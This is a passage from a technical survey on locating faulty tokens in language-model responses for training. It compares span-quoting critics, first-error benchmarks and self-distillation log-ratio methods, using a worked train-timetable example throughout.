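$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,z)}\left[\log p_\phi(z \mid x, y)\right], \qquad p_\phi(z \mid x,y) = \prod_{j} p_\phi(z_j \mid z_{<j}, x, y)$$

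This is ordinary next-token training. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of GPT-4o's text, given the prompt, the response and the preceding tokens of that text. The critique comes before the span list, so the model can use it when choosing spans. After training, the 8B model reads each new response and writes a critique and a span list in one output, and the program converts the list into labels as before. Researchers call such a model a reward model, although most reward models output a number instead of text.

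One weakness of this objective is that a misquoted word costs no more than any other unlikely word, even though it can make a whole span impossible to find. The unmatched rates above describe GPT-4o's annotations. They do not show how well the 8B model quotes once it works alone, and the results for other small critics are a reason to measure that separately. (Its training on thousands of correct quotes should help.)

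### Reasoning before quoting

Wang and colleagues also built a version without the reasoning and the critique, in which GPT-4o labelled spans directly. To compare the two, they checked the 8B models' labels against GPT-4o's. For tokens in poor spans, the results were:

| Text | Precision, with / without reasoning | Recall, with / without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.40 |
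| Answers to open questions | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.22 / 0.35 |
| Code | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.78 |

Reasoning made the labels more precise in all three cases, but in two of them the model found fewer of the faulty tokens. A judge model comparing the two sets of spans preferred those produced with reasoning 53% to 72% of the time. The judge had instructions to reward narrow, exact selections, so its preference is further evidence of precision but little evidence about recall.

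The prompt for code asks for the faulty segments before the written feedback, yet code still has the best scores. The test results are probably the reason, since an error message helps locate the fault and so reduces the reasoning needed to find it.

Strict output formats can accidentally suppress reasoning. Semin and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned briefly before answering without being told to, and that forcing them to begin with the structured answer removed this reasoning and could lower their scores. The solution is to let the critic reason freely first and apply the format only to its answer. Štulc and Drchal do this, and more reasoning raised every model's average F1, by 2.6 to 6.7 points. It did not help on every dataset, and it took more compute, with one model writing about 1,290 tokens of reasoning per text instead of 207.

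### How many words to mark

Wang and colleagues also tried having the critic label every token instead of selecting spans, and the model they trained on those labels wrote clearly worse summaries. About 70% of the summary tokens received a positive or negative label, mostly verbs and function words with no special bearing on quality. Selected spans covered about 30%, and the poor ones averaged seven tokens. Labelling every token also took about seven times as much output per response for open questions and over three times as much for code.

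This fits the train example. If a critic must label "so", "the" and "at", it has to make up a judgment about words that are neither right nor wrong. If it instead gives a short list of the words it blames, it can leave these out.

How short the list of quotes should be depends on how the quotes are used. Wang and colleagues argue for precision, because a label with the wrong sign pushes the model in the wrong direction, while a missing label only makes the update sparser. That argument is convincing when each quote directly becomes a −1. Maniparambil and colleagues can favour recall, because in their method a quote does not set the penalty by itself. A model rereads the response with the critique in view, and the penalty depends on how far its probabilities fall, so a mistaken quote may do no harm. When they wanted error labels to use as an answer key, they reversed the instruction and told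 the annotating model that one certain error was worth more than several doubtful ones.

### Critiques that quote nothing

People rarely write critiques in any of these formats. The critic of the train response complained about the conversion, the conclusion and the failure to mention delays without quoting any of the response.

A language model can supply the missing quotes. It reads the question, the response and the person's critique, divides the critique into separate complaints, and copies the words from the response that each complaint refers to. It keeps the person's own wording as the reason. For the train response, it should return "1 hour 25 minutes" for the first complaint, "in time" for the second, and no quote for the third. The search and the conversion to tokens then work as before.

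The model should now interpret the person's complaint without adding its own. If its input also includes the correct answer, it may mark 15:35 as wrong even though the person never mentioned it. That mark may be useful, but it isn't part of the person's critique. Keeping the two kinds of mark separate lets a trainer decide later whether to use both.

Allowing the model to return nothing is just as important. A closely related task is finding the answer to a question in a passage that may not contain one. In the legal passages that Štulc and Drchal used, half the questions had no answer. The models that tagged the text marked spans averaging 138 characters, while the correct answers averaged 63. A model that has to find the words behind a vague complaint may similarly mark a whole sentence when only a few words are at fault.

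Wang and colleagues have some evidence that human critiques can work. Their summary dataset includes human feedback, and a model trained on spans from that feedback did almost as well as one trained on GPT-4o's critiques. But summaries are short, so a complaint about one can refer to only a few places. In a solution with 500 sentences, "the conversion is wrong" could apply to dozens of them, so it is worth asking the person which one they meant.

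## How often the quoted words are the faulty ones

A critic can quote the response exactly and still blame the wrong words. If a critic of the train response quoted "After the walk", a program would find the phrase, and training would penalise three words that contain no error. To measure how often this happens, researchers need an answer key of gold spans. The result depends heavily on who made the key and how closely a quote must match it.

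### An answer key for long solutions

Maniparambil and colleagues built their key from Qwen3-1.7B's wrong solutions to mathematics problems at two levels of difficulty and to logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They kept only complete solutions that gave a final answer. They also dropped about half of the puzzles because the English wording was ambiguous, so an answer marked wrong might have been legitimate.

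A DeepSeek grader read the problem, a correct reference solution and the student's solution, then listed up to eight errors, quoting one sentence and giving a reason for each. It was instructed to leave out steps that were wrong only because of an earlier mistake. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 then judged each item separately, and were instructed to accept it only if the reasoning went wrong at the quoted sentence or within a sentence or two of it.

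A judge that sees a confident reason next to a sentence may simply agree with it. To measure this, the researchers replaced a quarter of the items with control sentences from similar positions in the solution and attached the original reasons. A careful judge should reject nearly all of these controls. The paper doesn't give their acceptance rate, so it is hard to know how lenient the judges were.

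Errors that both judges accepted form a strict key, and errors that Claude accepted form a lenient one. The results below use the lenient key. One advantage is that GPT-5.2, which was also the strongest critic in the test, did not help decide which errors counted. Under either key, a critic got no credit for finding an error the grader had overlooked, because the judges could remove items but not add any.

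### Within five sentences

Each critic saw the reference solution and could quote up to five places. A critic succeeded on a solution if at least one of its quotes lay within five sentences of a gold error. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 57% of the logic puzzles, 62% of the easier mathematics problems and 67% of the harder ones. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 22% to 27%, and Qwen3-1.7B, criticising its own solutions, on 18% to 21%.

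Five sentences either way is a generous allowance. The resulting 11-sentence window is several times the length of the whole train response, but it covers only around 2% of a solution, since the solutions were about 450 to 550 sentences long. The more serious leniency is that only one of the five quotes has to be that close.

The paper has no chance baseline, but we can calculate a rough one. In a solution of 500 sentences with one gold error, a quote placed at random has an 11/500, or 2.2%, chance of landing in the window. The probability that at least one of five random quotes lands there is 1 − (1 − 0.022)⁵, or about 11%. With three gold errors whose windows do not overlap, that probability rises to 29%. The table repeats the calculation for narrower and wider windows. The ranges cover the three sets of problems.

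| Critic | Within 2 sentences | Within 5 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48–59% | 57–67% | 65–73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13–16% | 22–27% | 31–40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B on its own solutions | 9–13% | 18–21% | 26–33% |
| Five random quotes, one gold error | 5% | 11% | 19% |
| Five random quotes, three gold errors | 14% | 29% | 49% |

GPT-5.2 is far above chance on either assumption, but the small critics may not be. Nearly all their rates fall between the two random rows, except that Qwen3-8B's rate within two sentences slightly exceeds the upper one, and the paper's examples include a solution with one gold error and another with three.

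Random quotes succeed three or four times as often within ten sentences of an error as within two, because the window is about four times as wide. GPT-5.2's rate rises by only a quarter to a third, so when it finds an error, its quote is usually very close to it. Its median distance from a gold error was one to three sentences. On the logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B's rate goes from 9% to 33%, about the increase that random placement would produce. On the mathematics problems its rate roughly doubles, so at least some of its quotes there seem not to be placed at random.

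Whether GPT-5.2 is accurate enough depends on the use. A quote three sentences away from the mistake still helps a reader find it among 500 sentences. But a training procedure that gives −1 to the quoted words needs more accuracy, because with a miss that large, every word it penalises may be correct. Some tolerance is fair, though, since the gold sentences are themselves only accurate to within a sentence or two. In the puzzle about Liam, for example, GPT-5.2 quoted the sentence just before the gold one, and its explanation correctly described the mistake.

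Longer solutions make the task harder. In a repeat of the test on two Olmo models, whose solutions run from 800 to 1,500 sentences, GPT-5.2's rate within five sentences fell to between 33% and 56%. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo found its own errors in 7% to 12% of solutions, and the 32-billion-parameter one in 8% to 21%. The answer key is also weaker here because Claude Sonnet 5 graded these solutions and, under the lenient rule, was also the only judge, so it was confirming its own list.

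### Right about the fault, wrong about the place

One of the failed self-critiques shows that a critic can understand a mistake without locating it. The problem asked for the residue of sin(1/z) at its poles. A residue is a number attached to a point where a function breaks down, and it equals the coefficient of 1/z when the function is written as a series around that point. Here the series is

$$\sin\frac{1}{z} = \frac{1}{z} - \frac{1}{6z^3} + \cdots$$

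so the residue at z = 0 is 1. Qwen3-1.7B noticed that the series has infinitely many such terms, which strictly makes z = 0 an "essential singularity" and not a pole. From this it wrongly concluded that there was no residue to find and answered 0.

The key listed three faulty sentences in this solution, all from the part where Qwen3-1.7B argued that without poles the residue must be zero or undefined. GPT-5.2 quoted those three and no others. When Qwen3-1.7B criticised its own solution, it quoted the final answer and then a line of its prompt, and its other three items repeated these two. But its explanation correctly stated that the residue at the essential singularity is 1.

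The critic had probably taken that number from the reference solution. A critic can correctly say that a final answer is wrong by comparing it with the reference, but it must follow the argument to find the sentence where the reasoning failed. Penalizing the final answer in training would discourage the model from writing 0 at the end of a derivation that leads to 0, and would leave the false claim about essential singularities unpenalized.

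### A critic trained on another model's labels

Wang and colleagues tested their critic, the Llama model they trained to imitate GPT-4o, on shorter texts. They compared its labels with GPT-4o's token by token, and had three human raters with knowledge of the field judge 100 items from each dataset as correct or incorrect. The precision and recall below are for the version that reasons before it quotes.

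| Text | Precision on poor tokens | Recall on poor tokens | F1 | Approved by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 86% |
| Answers to open questions | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Code | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 94% |

For every 100 tokens that GPT-4o blamed in the answers to open questions, the trained critic marked 22, plus about 26 others that GPT-4o had left neutral or praised. Its precision was therefore about 0.46, which is better than chance. GPT-4o left between 63% and 70% of tokens neutral, so if half of the rest were poor, marking tokens at random would give a precision between 0.15 and 0.19.

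Comparing the spans themselves gives a similar result. In the test answers from UltraFeedback, the dataset of open questions, GPT-4o marked 812 poor spans and the trained critic marked 528. Only 167 matched exactly, which is 21% of GPT-4o's spans and 32% of the critic's. The paper also lists 274 partial overlaps but doesn't make clear whether these include the exact matches. If they do, 52% of the critic's poor spans overlapped one of GPT-4o's; if they don't, 84% did. On code, 55% of the segments the critic blamed for errors matched GPT-4o's exactly, and 79% overlapped by at least 90%.

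Human raters approved 82% of the critic's work on open questions, while its F1 against GPT-4o was 0.30. Both can be true because the critic and GPT-4o can mark different words for the same error. In the train response, for example, GPT-4o might mark "1 hour 25 minutes" and "in time", while the trained critic marks only "15:35". A human rater checks the arithmetic, sees that the train arrives at 15:45, and approves, but the critic's precision and recall against GPT-4o's labels are both 0.

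The approval rate does not measure recall. Raters judged only the spans they were shown, and nobody asked them to list faults the critic had missed. A critic that marked one obvious fault per response and ignored the rest could therefore score 100%.

The comparison with GPT-4o probably understates precision. GPT-4o's lists are deliberately short, with at most two poor spans for a summary, so a reasonable mark can be missing from them. The human figure probably overstates precision, because people tend to accept marks made by others, as the planted errors in the translation studies showed. The true share of defensible marks on open questions is likely between 46% and 82%.

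Wang and colleagues do not report how often the three raters agreed or how they combined the votes, which is another reason to treat the approval rates cautiously. In the appendix on the human check, they also describe the raters as judging the trained critic, but elsewhere they cite the same percentages as evidence for the quality of GPT-4o's annotations. If the raters saw GPT-4o's spans, the approval rates do not measure the trained critic.

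Wang and colleagues argue that missing labels do less harm than wrong ones. This is a fair defence of a recall of 0.22, but it helps less with a precision of 0.46, unless most of the disputed marks turn out to be defensible.

### One judge's errors are another judge's sound steps

Any key written by a model reflects that model's habits. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) had two strong models label the same set of more than 60,000 steps in solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% of the steps wrong, and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 10.1% wrong. GPT-5-mini flagged almost everything that Claude flagged, so Claude accepted nearly half of the steps that GPT-5-mini flagged.

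The choice of judge hardly affected the critic's overall score. The evaluated critic had a balanced F1 of 71.0% with one model as the reference and 71.4% with the other. That is reassuring for comparing critics by a single score, but if someone used the judgments to penalise particular steps, about half of the penalties would depend on which judge they had picked.

### Finding the first wrong step

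Benchmarks with human labels avoid this problem, but most set a narrower task. On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' set of mathematics solutions, a model reads a solution in numbered steps and identifies the first wrong step or says that every step is correct. It gets no reference solution and no indication of whether the solution contains an error.

Scores on this task are also called F1, but they are calculated differently. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) defines the score as the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones. A model that always answers "no error" is right about every sound solution and no faulty one, so it scores 0. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools, uses a less strict simple average, the proportion of all runs in which the model's answer matches the human label. On that measure,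 always answering "no error" would earn a score equal to the share of runs without errors.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a method using only the position of steps could locate at most 19% to 23% of first errors in ProcessBench, depending on the set. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, located about half of the first errors in grade-school problems and a third in Olympiad-level ones.

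Strong models do much better. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter judge reaches 75.8. It is a process reward model, a type of model trained specifically to score steps. Early process reward models averaged between about 27 and 42, well below general models with a good prompt. Models have become far better at mathematics since o1-mini, so a current frontier model would very probably beat 87.9, perhaps by enough to reach the limit set by disputable labels.

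Scores fall again on harder solutions. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. Most of the problems require a proof, so there is no final answer to compare, and a step without proper justification counts as wrong. The table compares results for finding the first error on Hard2Verify and ProcessBench, using the same kind of F1 for both.

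| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (trained to score steps) | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The weaker models failed mainly by approving almost everything. Llama scored 2.5 because it rejected hardly any proofs, not because it blamed the wrong steps in the ones it rejected. It missed subtle errors in fluent proofs by stronger models, so a small critic may miss such errors in a larger model's work.

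GPT-5 could usually tell that something was wrong with a proof. When Pandit and colleagues derived a verdict on each whole proof from its step labels, GPT-5 scored 89.5, about 20 points higher than for naming the first wrong step. The human annotators of physics solutions also agreed on whether there was an error twice as often as on its exact location.

### Errors that show up late

One reason for the gap is that a mistake may not look like one when the model makes it. In the train response, "1 hour 25 minutes" is easy to check. But if the response had begun by assuming, without saying so, that the meeting was at the station, every sentence would seem fine until the step where the traveller starts walking. A judge that goes through the steps in order and stops at the first one that looks wrong would blame that step instead of the assumption.

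Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a method called PRO to deal with this. It checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the next step can reasonably build on it. If the checks disagree, PRO divides that part of the solution into smaller steps and repeats them. It then lists a few suspect steps, has a model repair each one, and tests whether the inconsistency disappears.

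On 400 grade-school solutions from ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-32B located 46% of first errors when it judged the whole solution in one go and 68% with PRO. The stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 located 81% either way, but with PRO it accepted 95% of sound solutions instead of 79%.

Seeing the rest of the solution also helps trained judges. Zhang and colleagues found that without the later steps, a judge located the first error in 49% of cases and blamed the wrong step in 38%. With the later steps, it blamed the wrong step in 16%. The main cause of misplaced blame was exploratory reasoning, in which a step that looks odd turns out to be useful. A critic that reads a finished response can see the later steps, unlike a judge that scores each step as the model writes it.

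Looking for the consequences of an error can produce more false alarms if the original step was not actually wrong. *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of a tool for inspecting chains of reasoning, describes a solution in which the tool wrongly marked an early statement about sums of consecutive integers as false because it had looked up a similar but different claim. It then flagged 18 steps in a row as consequences. Across all the test solutions, the study attributes 44% of the false alarms to steps that the tool judged to have inherited an error.

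As reasoning gets longer, the distance between a mistake and its first visible effect grows, and accuracy falls. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this with an artificial addition task in which each result depends on earlier ones. When the task was made four times larger than its smallest size, the score of a method that checks steps in order fell from 99% to 47%, and PRO's fell from 98% to 57%. Real chains of thought are usually far longer than the solutions in ProcessBench. Strong critics also struggle on DeltaBench, a 2025 benchmark built for these longer chains, according to the same paper.

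### Outside mathematics

Medical reasoning is harder to check because a statement can be medically correct in general and still be wrong for the patient. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested four models with four checking methods on 450 chains of medical reasoning, half of them with planted errors. No combination located more than 45% of the first errors. The combination that located the most, DeepSeek-V3.2 judging the whole chain at once, also rejected two thirds of the sound chains.

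Newer commercial models are clearly ahead in this field, though the best evidence comes from a different task. *MedPRMBench* (2026) has models judge every step and averages the F1 for faulty steps with the F1 for sound ones. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4, GPT-5.2 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 73.7, while open models averaged about 54.

The decisive mistake is also hard to find in the records of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools or other models. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether methods can identify the step that caused the failure in 126 unsuccessful runs. The best method tested was right 45% of the time, compared with 12% for a random choice. On another collection of failed runs, Zhang and colleagues report 28% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and 54% for their 14-billion-parameter judge, which they trained only on mathematics. Training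 a judge to trace errors may therefore transfer to new subjects better than expected, although GPT-4.1 is an old baseline.

### Models that could fix what they could not find

In 2024, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues published *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. Maniparambil and colleagues, who cite it as background, add that the paper also found that a classifier trained to locate mistakes could do so, an exception to the title's first claim.

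The first half is now out of date as a general statement. With only a prompt, o1-mini identified the first wrong step in 75% to 89% of the faulty solutions on ProcessBench, depending on the difficulty of the problems. The claim is still fair for small models, and it is partly true of much larger ones when the reasoning is very long or the text is a record of an agent's actions.

The second half is harder to assess, because pointing out where an error is helps only if the model can solve the rest of the problem. Maniparambil and colleagues started with 55 wrong solutions that Olmo-3-32B-Think had written for 39 hard math problems. The model critiqued each one with access to the reference solution. The researchers then cut the solution at the first sentence the critique flagged, inserted that item of the critique with the cue "Wait, I should correct this reasoning", and let the model continue.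 For comparison, they cut the same solutions at a fixed depth and inserted only the cue.

On the 19 problems that the model had failed in all eight earlier attempts, 9.3% of the continuations with a critique reached the right answer, compared with 4.3% of those without one. On all 39 problems, the figures were 13.4% and 10.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test changed both where the response was cut and what information the model received, so it cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

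More than 90% of the continuations on the unsolved problems still failed, which may be partly because the cuts were often in the wrong place. On problems of this difficulty, the model's own critiques came within five sentences of a gold error in only 21% of its solutions. When a cut falls after the real mistake, the model continues from text that still contains the mistake.

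## Reading blame from changes in token probabilities

A critic that quotes the faulty words has to find them and copy them exactly, and small models often fail at both. Another method avoids quotes by having the model recompute the probability of each token in its response with the critique in context, then assigning blame to the tokens that become less likely.

This rereading is a scoring pass, in which the model writes nothing new. At each position, it computes the probability of every possible next token given the response so far. Because the text already exists, the model can do this for all positions at once, which is much faster than writing. The developer needs to see the probabilities, so the method doesn't work with a commercial service that returns only text.

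Researchers usually call the model with the extra information the teacher and the same model without it the student. In their review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) describe such a teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed". Self-distillation trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, so that the student behaves as if it had the extra information.

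### The log-ratio and the KL divergence

The blame for the token y at position t is its log-ratio,

$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{question, critique, } y_{<t})}{P(y_t \mid \text{question, } y_{<t})}$$

where y with the subscript <t is the part of the response before that token. A negative value means that the critique makes the token less likely.

Suppose the critique of the train response is "The conversion is wrong, because 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes." With illustrative probabilities, and counting each clock time as one token, the two passes might give:

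| Token | Without the critique | With the critique | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hour" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| "25" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| "15:35" | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| "After" | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| "15:55" | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| "in" (of "in time") | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

The probability of the token "25" falls from 0.60 to 0.05, so its score is ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. This token gets the most blame even though the critique never quotes it.

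The false times also get some blame, and the amount depends on whether the teacher's predictions follow the earlier text or the critique. The words "1 hour 25 minutes" are already in the text when the model scores the arrival time. If the predictions follow those words, 15:35 is still the right continuation and its probability hardly changes. If they follow the critique, 15:45 becomes the likely continuation and 15:35 becomes unlikely. The log-ratio therefore mixes blame for the place where a fault begins with blame for the words that have to change because of it, and the method doesn't control the proportions.

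The log-ratio describes only the token that the model wrote. The KL divergence compares the two full sets of predictions. Suppose that without the critique the model gives 0.60 to "25", 0.35 to "35" and 0.05 to everything else, and that with the critique these become 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The KL divergence from the second set to the first is

$$0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.60} + 0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.35} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 0.73$$

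This measure has no sign, so a large value shows that the critique matters at this position but not whether the critique made the written token more or less likely.

### Training on the difference

Hübotter and colleagues turned this into a training method in January 2026, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization or SDPO. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \operatorname{stopgrad}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}))\big)$$

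where π gives the next-token probabilities of the model with parameters θ, x is the question and f is the feedback. The stopgrad operator holds the teacher still during an update. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

Lowering this loss amounts to reinforcement learning in which each possible next token ŷ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(\hat{y}) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

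For the token that the model wrote, the advantage is the log-ratio. The alternative tokens get advantages too. In the example, "35" gets ln(0.90/0.35), or +0.94, so the update both discourages "25" and encourages the right number. A −1 on a quoted span can discourage "25" but can't specifically encourage "35". To save memory, SDPO treats only the 100 most likely tokens at each position individually.

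In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n," which neither quotes the answer nor gives a corrected program. Python's range stops just before its second number, so the expression includes n. When the model rescores its answer with the feedback in context, most tokens keep roughly the same probability, and the larger changes occur where the range needs to be corrected.

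The main experiment used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest questions. The feedback included error messages, failed tests and, if there was one, a successful program from another rollout. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many responses.

Only part of that gain comes from blaming particular tokens. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per response, the method did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. The feedback evidently improves both the score assigned to the whole response and the way that score is divided among the tokens.

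*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) tests the distribution more directly, using a related method on an anagram-grouping task. Shuffling the advantages among the tokens of each response cut training accuracy at step 50 from 85.5% to 62.2%, while averaging them over ten-token windows made little difference. Blame seems to need to fall near the right token, but not exactly on it.

The 48.8% also needs qualifying, because SDPO trained and validated on the same 131 questions. Only the tests differed, with a random half available during training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced the gain on that split and then held out whole questions, using three models and four runs of each. SDPO did not improve performance on the unseen questions, and even on the training questions, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. The LiveCodeBench result therefore shows that a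 model can learn particular problems quickly from error messages, but it is poor evidence that the model programs better in general.

SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy on held-out questions about science and tool use, against 66.6% for GRPO. These tasks provided no written feedback, so the teacher's context included a successful rollout instead. The method also depends on the model's ability to use the information in its context. Its advantage was small on the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

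### Measuring the signal at known errors

One clear example doesn't show that blame usually lands on errors, so Maniparambil and colleagues tested this on wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, using the gold spans that both of their judges had accepted. They computed two measures from the same pair of scoring passes. Localisation uses the KL divergence to test whether the teacher's predictions change more at the error than elsewhere. Correction uses the log-ratio to test whether the student's own tokens become less likely at the error.

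Any text placed before a response changes its token probabilities somewhat, whatever the text says. To remove this effect, the researchers repeated each measurement with a placebo. The placebo for a critique is a critique of a response to another problem, and the placebo for a reference solution is another problem's solution of similar length. For extra context b and its placebo b̃, the two signals are

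$$\mathrm{KL}_t(b) - \mathrm{KL}_t(\tilde{b}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_t(b) - \Delta_t(\tilde{b})$$

Suppose a critique of an essay on Roman roads lowers the probability of "25" from 0.60 to 0.50, a log-ratio of −0.18. Subtracting this from the real critique's log-ratio of −2.48 leaves −2.30, which is the part due to the real critique's content.

Raw signals also vary a great deal from one solution to another, so the researchers compared each solution with itself. They averaged the signal over the 20 tokens that follow the first gold error sentence, then over up to 12 similar windows after sound sentences earlier in the solution. The error-span Z is

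$$Z = \frac{\text{mean after the error} - \text{mean of the control windows}}{\text{standard deviation of the control windows}}$$

If the log-ratio averages −0.40 after the error, and the control windows have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30, Z is −1. The researchers then subtracted the Z for a random error-free sentence treated as the error, so that a signal unrelated to errors scores about zero. Useful blame should have a positive localisation score and a negative correction score.

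The window starts only after the faulty sentence ends, so it excludes the erroneous words in that sentence. In the train response, the sentence with the wrong conversion ends at "15:35". The next 20 tokens include the inherited errors "15:55" and "in time", but not "25". A good score shows that the teacher lowers the probability of text that continues from the error, but it is weaker evidence that the erroneous words themselves get the blame.

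The table gives the scores for three models, each rereading its own solutions. Each cell has three scores, for logic puzzles, easier mathematics and harder mathematics, in that order.

| Model | Context in view | Localisation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | reference solution | −0.17, +0.14, +0.07 | +0.11, −0.14, +0.17 |
| | GPT-5.2 critique | +0.75, +0.99, +0.78 | −0.62, −0.90, −0.54 |
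| | its own critique | +0.16, +0.25, +0.18 | −0.07, −0.14, −0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | reference solution | +0.20, +0.11, −0.01 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.03 |
| | GPT-5.2 critique | +0.63, +0.89, +0.88 | −0.29, −0.59, −0.49 |
| | its own critique | +0.13, +0.41, +0.33 | −0.14, −0.18, −0.14 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | reference solution | +0.09, +0.21, +0.15 | −0.41, −0.09, −0.06 |
| | GPT-5.2 critique | +0.76, +0.96, +1.20 | −0.43, −0.50, −0.62 |
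| | its own critique | +0.47, +0.54, +0.40 | −0.01, −0.39, −0.42 |

With a reference solution in view, nearly all the scores are close to zero. On the harder mathematics problems, the reference even made Qwen3-1.7B's tokens after the error slightly more likely, and the 95% confidence interval for that score excludes zero. The signal averaged over a whole response also did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Using a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, did not help. Its localisation scores on the same solutions, with the reference in view, were between −0.05 and +0.13.

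The reference clearly had an effect in only one case, logic puzzles with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. The correction score there was −0.41, about the same as with GPT-5.2's critique. The paper doesn't count this as a success because the localisation score was only +0.09.

GPT-5.2's critiques moved the averages of both scores in the right direction in every case, but the scores are much less reliable for single solutions. With these critiques, localisation had the right sign in 67% to 75% of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, but correction did in only 46% to 57%. On the harder problems, the average correction score of −0.54 must come from a minority of solutions with large drops. Training may still benefit because it can average over thousands of responses, but someone using the scores to highlight the faulty words in one response would often highlight the wrong ones.

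Self-written critiques helped much less, especially with the smallest model. This fits how poorly they located errors, since Qwen3-1.7B quoted text near a gold error in only about a fifth of its solutions. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo did better, and its own critiques gave localisation scores about half as high as GPT-5.2's critiques did.

### The same test with human labels

Language models wrote and judged the gold spans in that test, so Maniparambil and colleagues repeated it on solutions from ProcessBench, where people had labelled the first wrong step. Two older models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematics-trained counterpart, reread solutions they had written. GPT-5 wrote the critiques without seeing the human labels.

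| Model | Context in view | Localisation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reference solution | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| | GPT-5 critique | +1.25 | −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | reference solution | +0.27 | −0.26 |
| | GPT-5 critique | +0.80 | +0.13 |

The localisation result holds up well, but the correction result is less convincing. The paper describes the reference as flat on correction too, yet for the mathematics model the reference had a better correction score than the critique. The critique became corrective only after the researchers excluded the tokens it quoted.

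This probably happens because language models tend to repeat text they have just seen. A critique that quotes "1 hour 25 minutes" can raise the probability the teacher assigns to those words, even though it cites them as an error. Hübotter and colleagues similarly found that adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt biased the teacher towards repeating it, and accuracy after training fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

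In the ProcessBench test, correction appeared only when the critique pointed inside the human-labelled step. A scoring pass can therefore spread a critic's blame over the tokens, but it does not fix a critic's mistake about where the error is.

### What the quote and the reason contribute

The table gives the full results of removing the quotes or the reasons from GPT-5.2's critiques of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, with the three sets of problems in the same order as before.

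| Teacher | Part of the critique in view | Localisation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | quotes and reasons | +0.75, +0.99, +0.78 | −0.62, −0.90, −0.54 |
| | reasons only | +0.48, +0.75, +0.61 | −0.47, −0.58, −0.30 |
| | quotes only | +0.71, +0.94, +0.69 | −0.16, −0.39, −0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | quotes and reasons | +1.20, +1.09, +0.91 | −0.79, −0.96, −0.62 |
| | quotes only | +0.82, +1.17, +0.90 | +0.21, −0.22, +0.03 |

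The paper concludes that the quote supplies the location and the reason supplies the correction, which is broadly right. With the smaller teacher, quotes alone keep at least 88% of the localisation score. With the larger teacher, quotes alone produce hardly any correction, and on the puzzles they seem to push in the wrong direction, although the confidence interval for that score includes zero.

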